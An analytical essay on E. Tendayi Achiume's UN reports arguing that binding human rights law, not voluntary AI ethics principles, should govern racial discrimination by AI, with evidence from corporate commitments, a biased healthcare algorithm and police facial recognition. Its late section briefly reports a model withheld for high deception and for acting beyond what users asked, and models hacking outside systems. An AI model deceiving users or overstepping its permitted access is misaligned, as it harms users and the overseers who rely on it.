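# E. Tendayi Achiume's case for binding human rights law over voluntary AI ethics

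## Voluntary AI principles and human rights law before 2020

E. Tendayi Achiume is a Stanford law professor who works on international human rights, refugee and migration law. In November 2017 the United Nations Human Rights Council appointed her Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism, a post she held until 2022. She was the first woman in the role since its creation in 1993, according to her biography on Stanford Law School's *E. Tendayi Achiume* page. Two of her reports, from 2020 and 2021, deal with racial discrimination in "emerging digital technologies", her term for networked and predictive technologies, many of them built on big data and AI. In *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies*, Achiume (2020) argued that ethical guidelines for AI may add to the law that States have already accepted, but that States must not let them replace it.

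A Special Rapporteur is an unpaid expert who works independently of governments. Rapporteurs can investigate, take up complaints with governments, visit countries that agree to a visit, and publish findings that name States and companies. Their reports are not legally binding, and rapporteurs cannot fine a company or order a State to compensate a victim. When Achiume writes that States "must" do something, the statement has only the legal force of the treaty it relies on.

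### What the companies promised

Technology companies began publishing voluntary AI ethics principles, which are statements of values that no court or regulator enforces, in about 2016. Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* dates the company's first set to 2016. Jessica Fjeld, who later led a Harvard study of such documents, recalled that by early 2018 she felt she was hearing about "a new set of AI principles every other day" (Berkman Klein Center, *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, 2020).

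In *The Future Computed* (2018), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Harry Shum, who ran its AI research, listed the company's second set of AI principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusivity, transparency, and accountability. They did not offer the list as a replacement for law, and they said in their announcement that AI would also require "the evolution of laws".

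Google's principles of the same year were more detailed. The company published them days after confirming that it would not renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, as the Associated Press' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported. Google set itself seven objectives and described them as concrete standards that would govern its research and products. One was to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, under which it promised to "seek to avoid unjust impacts on people", particularly those connected with race, ethnicity, nationality and similar characteristics. It also ruled out four kinds of work, including most weapons and any technology "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google promises people "appropriate" opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal. It decides what is appropriate,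 and no outside body has a role in checking under the principles.

IBM aimed its Principles for Trust and Transparency more at its business clients. The principles state that the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence and that data and insights belong to their creator.

Critics soon doubted that voluntary AI principles changed what companies built. In 2019 Amnesty International argued that Google's principles had not stopped Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and that protest by employees and human rights groups seemed to have stopped it. Amnesty was one of those groups, so it was judging its own influence. It made an exception for Microsoft, which had turned down facial recognition contracts for two potential clients over human rights concerns, but found that other companies were not reporting publicly how their ethics work affected the products they developed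 or the contracts they accepted. Without such reports, outsiders could hardly tell whether a principle had stopped a harmful product.

### How many of the documents rest on human rights law

Governments, universities and professional bodies were also writing principles, and in 2019 the OECD and an expert group of the European Commission added theirs. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 such documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, while no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

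The documents shared mainly a vocabulary. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 and justice or fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all of them, and the writers meant different things by the same word. Some who called for transparency wanted source code disclosed, while others wanted to know how data was used or what a system's limitations were. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tended to propose audits, whereas companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Jobin and colleagues counted terms ranging from "consistency" to "remedy" and "redress" under justice or fairness, so a document could be among the 68 without offering anything to people harmed by an AI system.

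Two of the same researchers, Ienca and Vayena (2020), then wrote *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for the Council of Europe's committee on AI. It reviewed 116 documents, excluding those by intergovernmental organisations, and found that publication had peaked in 2018. Sixty-two of the documents (53%) explicitly stated that AI should promote or respect human rights or should not violate them. Even a single sentence was enough for a document to count. Fears of discrimination and inequality were less common in private-sector documents than in those from governments and universities.

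In *Emerging Consensus on ‘Ethical AI’*, a review in *Global Policy*, Fukuda‐Parr and Gibbons (2021) applied the stricter test of whether a document is based on human rights law. They chose 15 guidelines that looked strongest on human rights and on global health. Even among these, only about half were both based on international human rights law and included the principles the reviewers were looking for, namely equality, participation and accountability. The share among the 116 documents is therefore probably well below half, though the exact figure cannot be calculated from these two studies. The guidelines that used an ethics framework were particularly weak on accountability, often covering transparency but leaving out enforcement.

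Fukuda‐Parr and Gibbons also argue that these guidelines use human rights as a rhetorical device to obscure the lack of enforceable standards. The guidelines clearly lack such standards, but it is harder to establish from the texts alone that the writers meant to obscure this. Some may simply have used the language of rights because it was familiar.

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) described a "normative core" of shared themes, divided it into 47 principles, and recorded notable differences in how the documents it surveyed interpreted them. Achiume cites the survey when she observes that corporate documents increasingly mentioned human rights, and even equality and non-discrimination. Her June 2020 argument starts from the gap between those mentions and any means of holding a company to them.

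OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize “ethics” over human rights?* suggests that competition between Europe, the United States and China made governments and companies reluctant to constrain innovation, and that general ethical language constrained it less. It cites Google's AI principles, in which Google concedes that the line between fair and unfair bias "differs across cultures and societies". Under human rights law, a restriction on a right such as privacy must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. Courts have applied those terms for decades, so a person who disagrees with the outcome can challenge it on specific grounds. Defenders of ethics guidelines argued, as did the European Commission's expert group, that law can lag behind technology and that ethics can ask for more than legal compliance. Achiume's position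 is compatible with that argument, as long as the legal minimum stays in force.

### The law Achiume relies on

That minimum comes chiefly from the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (the Racial Discrimination Convention), which binds the States that have joined it. Under article 1(1), racial discrimination means making a distinction between people, excluding or restricting them, or preferring some to others, based on their race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin, if this has the "purpose or effect" of denying or weakening their equal enjoyment of human rights in public life, whether political, economic, social or cultural.

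The words "or effect" matter most for AI. Few developers intend to harm a racial group, so a prohibition that required proof of intent would not cover most of the cases Achiume describes. By contrast, the human rights clause in Google's list of excluded work covers only technologies whose *purpose* violates those rights. Google did address effects in its objective on bias, but it promised only to try to avoid them.

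Citing guidance from the committee of experts that monitors the Convention, Achiume reads the treaty as a commitment to equality in substance, which requires States to act against unintentional and indirect discrimination as well as deliberate discrimination. On this reading, software could make a distinction "based on" race even if it never receives a person's race. She adds that the prohibition of racial discrimination is a peremptory norm, which means that States cannot agree among themselves to set it aside.

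Achiume's report distinguishes direct, indirect and structural discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating people worse because of their race or ethnicity. As an example, she cites reports that the Chinese state used facial recognition and a network of surveillance cameras to look exclusively for Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, based on their appearance, and to record their movements.

Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule or system puts a racial or ethnic group at an unjustified disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Achiume's clearest example is an algorithm that a leading US health services company used to identify high-risk patients for extra care programmes. The algorithm predicted risk from past medical costs, on the assumption that costs reflect need. It consistently gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients, which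 made them less likely to get a place in the programmes. Its developers had considered it "race-blind" because race was not an input. Hospitals, insurers and government agencies were using this algorithm and similar ones to help manage the care of more than 200 million people a year.

Structural discrimination is disadvantage that laws, institutions and technologies produce together and that no single decision explains. In the United States, for example, police watch Black and Latino neighbourhoods more closely and so record more crime there. Predictive software uses those records to direct officers back to the same streets. Courts in several states then use risk assessment tools that often weigh prior arrests and postal codes, and the scores affect sentences. A programmer could correct one of these tools without changing the rest of the process.

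Achiume's legal support is less consistent than the examples suggest. She can cite the committee's guidance on direct and indirect discrimination, but her claim that States must adopt a "structural understanding" of the prohibition is largely her own argument, based on the treaty's aim of substantive equality and its duty to amend laws that perpetuate discrimination. The word "structural" does not appear in article 1(1), and a government that wanted to resist her recommendations would probably raise that first.

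### How treaties reach companies

International human rights law directly binds only States. A company that sells a discriminatory algorithm cannot breach the Racial Discrimination Convention because it is not a party to it. But Article 6 of the Convention requires States to provide effective protection and remedies through their courts and other institutions, and a right to seek reparation for damage. Achiume reads this, alongside other treaties and the guidance of the committees that monitor them, as a duty to ensure remedies for discrimination by private companies too, and to oversee technology companies closely.

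This indirect route matters to the patient with the wrongly low risk score because her claim against the software company needs a national law that covers what the company did. If her State has not passed one, it may be in breach of the Convention, and she may still have nobody to sue.

The 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights address companies more directly. Under them, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights regardless of States' positions, and should carry out continuing human rights due diligence. This means assessing their actual and potential effects on human rights, acting on the findings, tracking whether the response works, and communicating how they are dealing with the effects. A UN project that applies the Guiding Principles to digital technology extends due diligence to a product's conception, design and testing, and to its underlying data sets.

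In the health care case, a developer would first compare the risk scores of Black and white patients with how sick they were. After finding the gap, it would replace cost with a better measure of need, check the new scores over time, and publish the results. The first step requires data on race or ethnicity. Achiume points out that some European Union countries prohibit collecting such data, which she regards as an obstacle to meeting their duties under the Convention.

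Like Google's and Microsoft's principles, the Guiding Principles are not binding law. But companies do not write them for themselves, and they call for remedies for the people affected. OpenGlobalRights conceded that it was still unclear what a good remedy for harm done by AI would look like. Achiume wanted States to build legally binding obligations into the framework.

### The Toronto Declaration

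In May 2018, a few weeks before Google published its principles, Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now launched the Toronto Declaration at RightsCon, an annual conference on technology and human rights. The declaration covers equality and non-discrimination in machine learning, the branch of AI in which software finds patterns in data. More than 30 people from human rights groups, universities, law and technology policy drafted it, much of it in a one-day session.

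The Declaration sets out what States' existing legal obligations and companies' existing responsibility to carry out due diligence require for machine learning. It reduces due diligence for companies to three steps: identifying discriminatory outcomes that a system might produce, preventing or mitigating them and tracking how well that works, and being open about these efforts. The Declaration is itself voluntary, and Jobin and colleagues counted it among their 84 guidelines, but its claim to authority comes from the law it restates.

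Civil society groups widely endorsed the Declaration. Representatives of some large technology companies had contributed to the wording, but according to Amnesty International even those who had been happy to help avoided endorsing it publicly. They told Amnesty that the text read as though angry people had written it and that "it would be used against them to hold them accountable". This evidence is second-hand, and Amnesty, one of the Declaration's sponsors, did not name the companies. If the account is accurate, the companies objected less to the Declaration's values, which their own principles largely shared, than to the prospect of enforcement.

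Two years later, Achiume presented the Declaration as a model for combining ethical guidelines, which give practical instructions, with binding law, which makes equality an obligation.

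## June 2020: why Achiume says companies cannot be left to regulate themselves

Achiume argues against self-regulation in only a few paragraphs of the June 2020 report, mostly in one. Her argument depends on a longer account of who builds emerging digital technologies, who profits from them and who has to live with the results.

### From unequal societies to unequal software

Achiume first argues that software reflects the values and interests of the people who design and use it, and with them the inequalities of their society. She therefore rejects the common belief that technology is neutral. She cites a 2019 review of 189 facial recognition algorithms from 99 developers, which found that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one. With so many developers involved, carelessness at one or two firms is unlikely to explain the disparity.

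A few companies have most of the influence over these technologies. Seven of them, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, held two thirds of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms, while Africa's share was 1.3%. Achiume quotes research describing the places that develop large AI systems in the West as "extremely white, affluent, technically oriented, and male". The products are also used in countries their designers may know little about. In Myanmar, nationalist groups and military actors used Facebook to worsen discrimination and violence against the Rohingya minority. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Senate in 2018 that the company's AI could not detect hate speech in such contexts.

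Achiume accepts that the most powerful companies may have no racist intentions and may simply want to make money. But she argues that in an economy already divided by race, maximising profit will typically be compatible with that division and will often deepen it. Facebook used to let advertisers exclude users with certain "ethnic affinities", which a landlord could use to keep Black people from seeing a housing advertisement. Facebook's revenue would come from the landlord rather than from the people he excluded, who would hardly have known that the advertisement existed. When Achiume presented her report to the Human Rights Council, she said that companies such as Facebook "actively profit from misinformation, discrimination and intolerance", according to UN News' *Independent rights expert says emerging technologies entrenching racism, discrimination*.

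Achiume is more cautious in the report, where she writes that the incentive to protect human rights "can" conflict with profit, and that when the stakes are high, duties to shareholders "will tend to" matter more than the rights of groups that cannot hold the company to account. Her argument is therefore consistent with a company sometimes giving up revenue for a principle. She expects self-regulation to fail mainly where it is expensive and where the people it should protect have little market power.

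Even well-intentioned technology companies would not solve the problem, because they tend to treat discrimination as a fault in data or code that engineers can remove. Achiume wants closer scrutiny of engineering, but she thinks the problem is mainly political, social and economic. In the health care case, developers could correct the risk scores by using a better measure of need, but they could not change the fact that equally sick Black patients had generated lower costs. Achiume therefore wants experts on racial discrimination to be involved at every stage and the affected communities to help make the decisions.

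She also sees a "genuine risk" that companies will refer to human rights for public relations without changing what they do, though she does not document a case of it. The risk is plausible partly because outsiders can rarely check. Contracts and intellectual property law shield code and data from scrutiny, and sometimes even the programmers cannot explain how a system reached its result. A person who sues for discrimination usually has to prove it, while the company faces few legal requirements to show that its system does not discriminate, and voluntary principles do not change this.

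### What she concludes

Achiume calls relying on companies to regulate themselves "a mistake, and an abdication of State responsibility". In calling it a mistake, she predicts how companies will behave, and evidence could prove her wrong. Her charge of abdication rests on what States owe under treaties such as the Racial Discrimination Convention, so it would hold even if every company kept its promises. A State that has agreed to provide effective remedies fails to do so if an injured person can only appeal to a company's goodwill.

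Achiume does not oppose AI ethics, so long as it does not replace developing and enforcing "existing legally binding obligations". She writes that human rights law will "by no means be a panacea", but that it has an important role in identifying harms and ensuring accountability for them.

### Where the "little measurable effect" claim comes from

The prediction about companies rests partly on Achiume's empirical claim that ethical commitments "have little measurable effect on software development practices" unless companies tie them directly to structures of accountability in the workplace. She took the sentence almost word for word from *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018), the annual report of a research institute at New York University. The report's version has the words "as studies show".

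Whittaker and colleagues are more careful in the body of their report. They write that empirical study of ethics codes "is only beginning" and that preliminary results are not promising. They then describe a single experiment, by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), on whether a code changes engineers' decisions. It is reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) is a professional body for computer scientists.

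McNamara and his colleagues recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture was built on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it. They told the control group only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, and for each chose one of two actions or answered "unsure". In one scenario, modelled on a real dispute, the choice was between downloading company code to a personal drive to work on it at home and staying late at the office.

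The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any vignette, among either students or professionals. In the vignette about the personal drive, 5 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to download, compared with 6 of the 56 who had not. The researchers checked whether the students had opened the full code or spent time on the page, and excluding the two who had done neither made no difference.

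This is weaker support than Achiume's sentence needs. The researchers note that they measured what people said they would do, that real decisions rarely come down to two options, and that a larger sample might have produced significant results. Their figures suggest that sample size matters. On another question about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code (71%) chose the first option, compared with 28 of 56 (50%) in the control group. The gap was not significant after correction for the number of vignettes, but an experiment this size could easily miss a moderate effect. The control group had also heard an ethical message, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no message.

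The experiment also tested the ACM code, a professional code for individuals, whereas Achiume was writing about principles that companies adopt for themselves. The themes the researchers drew from developers' online discussions included user data, code quality and honesty to customers, but not racial discrimination. Most importantly, no group was told that the law required one of the choices, or that anyone would check or punish the wrong one, so the experiment cannot show that binding rules work better. It also cannot support the second half of Achiume's sentence, because the researchers did not test a code backed by accountability at work.

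Earlier research was more favourable to codes than Achiume or the AI Now report suggests. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. In their own study, awareness of the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to detect and cheat pollution tests, did seem to matter. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal was willing to write similar software, while those who did not mention it were more likely to be willing. Volkswagen had by then paid about $30 billion in compensation, so the students may have learned from the harm, the penalty or both.

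Whittaker and colleagues had other reasons for doubting corporate ethics, including Google's censored search project for China. They also pointed out that Facebook's and Twitter's share prices fell sharply after the companies announced new efforts against misinformation and more spending on security and privacy. Investors had other reasons to sell that summer, including Twitter's loss of a million users, but the episode is better evidence for Achiume's point about shareholders than the vignettes are for her point about codes. In 2020, the claim of "little measurable effect" was a reasonable suspicion supported by one small experiment.

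### The record from 2023 to 2026

There is now more evidence about what companies do with voluntary commitments. In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on safety. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

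Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Two researchers scored each item separately, agreeing about three quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The team used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights.

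These percentages measure compliance only indirectly, through published evidence. A zero could mean that a company did nothing, or that it acted but published no evidence, which for security may be sensible. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

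The results on individual indicators are a better test of Achiume's argument than the average. Every company published its models' capabilities, something the researchers say the market rewards. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand what the technology can and cannot do. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which required evidence that the company had such a team and gave it adequate resources or authority. Achiume thought ethics could have no effect without "structures of accountability" in the workplace, and an empowered team is close to that. By their own published evidence, the other 14 of the 16 companies did not meet this condition.

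The scoring barely covers racial discrimination. The title of the seventh commitment mentions "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", but its text commits companies to empowering safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. The researchers took their 30 indicators from the text, so none explicitly mentions discrimination. A company could have scored 100% without publishing any comparison of how its systems treat different racial groups.

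A company can easily withdraw a promise, as Google did in February 2025 when it removed from its AI principles the list of work it would not do, including the pledges on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained in a company blog post that there was global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles still include commitments to avoid unfair bias and respect widely accepted principles of human rights. The removed pledges had lasted less than seven years, and Google needed nobody's permission to drop them. They may have influenced its decisions in the meantime, but Google abandoned them when its view of its interests changed, as one would expect from Achiume's argument.

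Binding rules do not always last longer than voluntary promises. The next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which Wang and colleagues count as a mandatory measure, but nobody formally withdrew the voluntary commitments of 2023. Achiume can partly answer this objection because she relies on treaties, which a new president cannot rescind as he can an executive order.

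OpenAI provided the best recent evidence against Achiume's prediction. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. OpenAI had earlier described the model as state-of-the-art in software engineering and science, so it probably gave something up by not releasing it.

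Here an internal standard stopped a product, which is evidence against the idea that voluntary standards are only public relations. It fits Achiume's narrower claim better, because OpenAI had given people inside the company the job of applying the standard. But a model that deceives its users is also a bad product for paying customers, so safety and commercial interest were at least partly aligned. A model that worked well for most customers but badly for a small ethnic minority would be a harder test of voluntary standards. OpenAI's internal checks had also not always prevailed. One day after the announcement, The New York Times reported that executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

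On the day of that report, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The Accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, and it leaves room for later laws. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

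The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it provides for compliance checks. In early December the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date. The first deadline is weeks away, so it is too early to judge the results. The companies will hire the auditors themselves, and the stated purpose of the controls is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The Accord gives no legal claim to someone who loses a job or a loan because of a discriminatory model.

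The evidence supports Achiume's view that voluntary commitments are fragile and offer little to people harmed by discrimination, but not a general claim that they have no effect. There is also little evidence on whether law would have done better, since, as Wang and colleagues note, most of the policies are too recent to compare voluntary and mandatory rules properly.

### The case for ethics

Despite their criticism, Whittaker and colleagues list several uses for ethical principles. Principles give people a shared language for arguing about technology, raise awareness of its risks, and set a public standard that employees and others can later use to judge a company.

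Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the more theoretical defence in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018). He distinguishes "hard" ethics, the moral reasoning people use to make or challenge law, from "soft" ethics, which concerns what people ought to do beyond what the law requires. Law always leaves some choices open, and soft ethics is meant to guide them. For example, a bank may be legally free to use a lending model that is slightly less accurate for one ethnic group, but its managers still have to decide whether they should. For Floridi, soft ethics comes after compliance and works only where the law is already reasonably good, so a company cannot use it as an excuse for ignoring the law or for having no law at all.

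Achiume puts law and ethics in the same order. Her complaint is about companies and governments that offer ethics where the law is missing.

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti raises a different objection, that companies and their critics both reduce moral philosophy to a tool. Companies engage in "ethics washing" when they use ethical language to make self-regulation look acceptable. Some critics react by dismissing ethics altogether, as if it consisted only of company codes and advisory boards, which Bietti calls "ethics bashing". Bietti argues that moral philosophy is a way of examining reasons, including the reasons for having a law and for changing it.

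Achiume mostly avoids ethics bashing, since her target is the "ethics-based approaches" that technology companies promote. She also needs the kind of reasoning that Bietti defends, because her structural reading of the Convention depends on showing why disadvantage that no single decision caused should count as discrimination. She can cite legal authorities for part of the answer, but the rest is a moral argument about equality.

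Achiume still differs from Floridi in wanting States to ensure that ethical frameworks are "grounded in" binding human rights principles. If she means only that a framework may not fall below those principles, Floridi could agree. If she means that ethics must take all its standards from existing law, it would be much harder to criticise that law on ethical grounds. She does not say which she means, although her acceptance of "flexible, practical" guidelines suggests the first. The question matters most to engineers in countries that have not yet passed the laws she calls for. Until those laws pass, she can offer them mainly the due diligence described in the Guiding Principles, which is itself voluntary.

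## 2020 and 2021: the binding duties she proposed and how such duties have worked

Most of the duties in the June 2020 report fall on governments, both as users of technology and as regulators of the companies that make it. Achiume lists them roughly in the order a public body would face them, from gathering data to repairing the harm a system has done.

Achiume says states should first collect and publish statistics broken down by race and ethnicity. Without them, nobody can see that a seemingly neutral system is treating one group worse. She wants people to state their own ethnicity, their privacy to be protected, and the groups concerned to take part.

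Achiume would place the heaviest duty on public authorities. Before adopting a system, an authority would have to carry out a human rights impact assessment, a study of whose rights the system may harm and how to prevent that harm. Representatives of marginalised racial and ethnic groups would have to play a real part in designing and carrying out the assessment. Achiume rules out "a purely or even mainly voluntary approach" to these assessments.

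Public authorities should also use only systems that independent experts can audit. A police force would then have to reject any product whose maker did not allow such an audit, which would put pressure on companies without regulating them directly. Achiume called Canada's rules on automated decisions in the public sector "an important first step", but she cited only the policy itself, not evidence of how departments were applying it. If an assessment finds a risk that nobody can yet reduce, the State may have to ban public bodies from using the technology until someone can. Her example is San Francisco, which barred its own departments from using facial recognition.

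Her demands on companies are less exact. She says States should work with technology companies, partly through binding rules, to bring racial and ethnic minorities into decisions about design, and should make companies' due diligence comply with the legal prohibition of racial discrimination. She welcomed a European Commission plan to make due diligence compulsory, provided it was enforced. She says States "must ensure" that victims receive remedies, but says only that companies such as Google and Tencent "have an important role to play".

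### Bans and borders

In July 2020, seven organisations and four scholars welcomed the report but pressed harder for bans than it had. Achiume had written that preventing discrimination "may" sometimes require a ban. Amnesty International's *Joint civil society statement* (2020) calls for an outright ban on technologies that have had, or will have, significant racially discriminatory effects. The signatories also argued that some technologies might always affect racial groups differently, however accurate they became. They described facial recognition, emotion recognition and "so-called predictive analytics" as discriminatory at the time. Predictive analytics is a very broad category that would include software that predicts which patients need more care.

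Achiume came somewhat closer to the signatories' position when she wrote about borders. In *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance*, a November 2020 report to the UN General Assembly, Achiume (2020) gave two reasons for treating borders separately: non-citizens have fewer legal protections, and governments have wide powers over immigration that courts often cannot review. One of her examples is a risk assessment tool in the United States that always recommended detaining immigrants, whatever their criminal history.

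She now asked for an immediate moratorium on buying, selling, transferring or using surveillance technology until States had put human rights safeguards in place. This reversed the default in the June report, under which a public body could adopt a system once it had assessed it. She also asked States to legally oblige private companies to prevent, combat and remedy discrimination caused by digital border technologies, a much firmer demand than her earlier wording on companies.

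The border report makes her first duty look riskier. In June she had urged States to collect more data on race. In November she recalled that Nazi Germany had gathered data on Jewish communities to carry out the Holocaust, and that ethnic registries had helped the killers in Rwanda. The two positions are compatible if her safeguards work, but a refugee who must give fingerprints to get food can hardly insist on those safeguards.

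Some UN agencies also collect such data, and the UN had taken biometrics, such as fingerprints and iris scans, from more than 8 million people. Achiume therefore demanded that the International Organization for Migration (IOM) and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, analyse a technology for discrimination before adopting it, reject it if nobody can show that it meets equality requirements, and accept independent oversight. She also said migrants and refugees should be able to hold the agencies directly accountable. She wanted other UN humanitarian bodies to meet the same demands. One of them, the World Food Programme, had been criticised for a $45 million contract with the data company Palantir, because the programme held data on 92 million aid recipients.

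In *Racial and xenophobic discrimination and the use of digital technologies*, Achiume (2021) repeated most of these recommendations to the Human Rights Council. The committee that monitors the Racial Discrimination Convention had issued new guidance on racial profiling by police, and she added that States should follow it, including its advice on AI. Her demands on UNHCR were slightly milder than in 2020, when she had told the agency to "adopt" mandatory policies for analysing discrimination. She now asked it to make sure that its policies worked.

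### The health care algorithm under her duties

The American algorithm that gave Black patients risk scores that were too low shows what an assessment would have to measure. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access, rare for outsiders, to the algorithm's inputs and scores at a large academic hospital and to the patients' later costs and health. They compared 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black with 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically picked out patients above the 97th percentile of risk for a programme of extra care, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

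At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (Achiume's own sentence on this result is garbled.)

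A careless assessment would have missed the bias, because the algorithm's cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. The bias appears only when someone compares the scores with illness, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty with transport or childcare, lower trust in the health system and doctors' own prejudice. This supports Achiume's demand to involve affected groups, since a patient who cannot take time off work to see a doctor knows something that an engineer checking cost predictions may not consider, which is that low spending is a poor sign of good health.

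The assessment would also have to check whether human review corrects the scores. In this case, human review barely corrected them. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of risk would have raised the share to 26.9%.

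The researchers then trained new versions of the algorithm to predict different things. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The second version was less useful to a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients, because its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. An assessment can reveal that choice, but somebody still has to decide what the programme is for.

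These results also count against a broad ban on predictive analytics. The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new version that predicted a mixture of health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. A ban would have deprived sick patients of every race of a tool that its makers could greatly improve.

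No law forced the manufacturer to cooperate, so the episode is also evidence that companies sometimes correct discrimination voluntarily. But the manufacturer acted only after outsiders with unusual access had found the fault, and when the paper appeared, the improvement was still only planned for a future version.

Achiume's June 2020 duties would have covered only some users of the algorithm. A government agency would have had to assess it before adopting it, but a private hospital or insurer would not, because her compulsory assessments cover adoption "by public authorities". Private users would have faced only voluntary due diligence, and the firmer duties on companies in her border reports concern border technology.

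For people already harmed, she lists five forms of remedy, which could apply to the patients as follows.

| Remedy | What it means | For a patient with a wrongly low score |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Returning victims to their situation before the violation | A corrected score and, if she qualifies, a place in the programme |
| Compensation | Paying for damage that has a measurable value, including physical and mental harm | Money for a hospital stay that earlier care would have prevented |
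| Rehabilitation | Providing medical, psychological, legal and social help | Treatment for a condition that worsened while she waited |
| Satisfaction | Stopping the violation, disclosing the truth, accepting responsibility and, where appropriate, punishing those responsible | A letter explaining the fault, and a public admission of it |
| Guarantees of non-repetition | Reforming institutions and their oversight | A rule that developers must test scores against illness, with outside checks |

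Compensation would be hard to obtain. The simulation shows how many places Black patients lost as a group, but an individual patient would have to show that she would have received a place and that it would have helped her. A letter explaining the fault would be far easier to provide, and without one she would probably never learn that she had a claim.

The legal basis for Achiume's five remedies is also uneven. She takes them from UN guidelines on gross violations of human rights, and a hospital could argue that choosing the wrong thing to predict is not a gross violation. Article 6 of the Racial Discrimination Convention does not require a gross violation, but it leaves States to work out what reparation includes.

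### Police facial recognition in South Wales

Less than two months after Achiume's first report, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled on a duty similar to the assessments she wanted. South Wales Police had been using live facial recognition at public events since May 2017. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), the force deployed it about 50 times and may have scanned around 500,000 faces, comparing them with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, was near the cameras twice and was not on a watchlist. He lost on every ground in 2019, then won on three of his five grounds of appeal in August 2020.

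The ground most relevant to Achiume's argument was the public sector equality duty, which requires British public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The police had written an equality assessment in April 2017 and never wrote another. The judges held that the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. According to the Law Gazette, the force had breached its duty on both dates and was still in breach.

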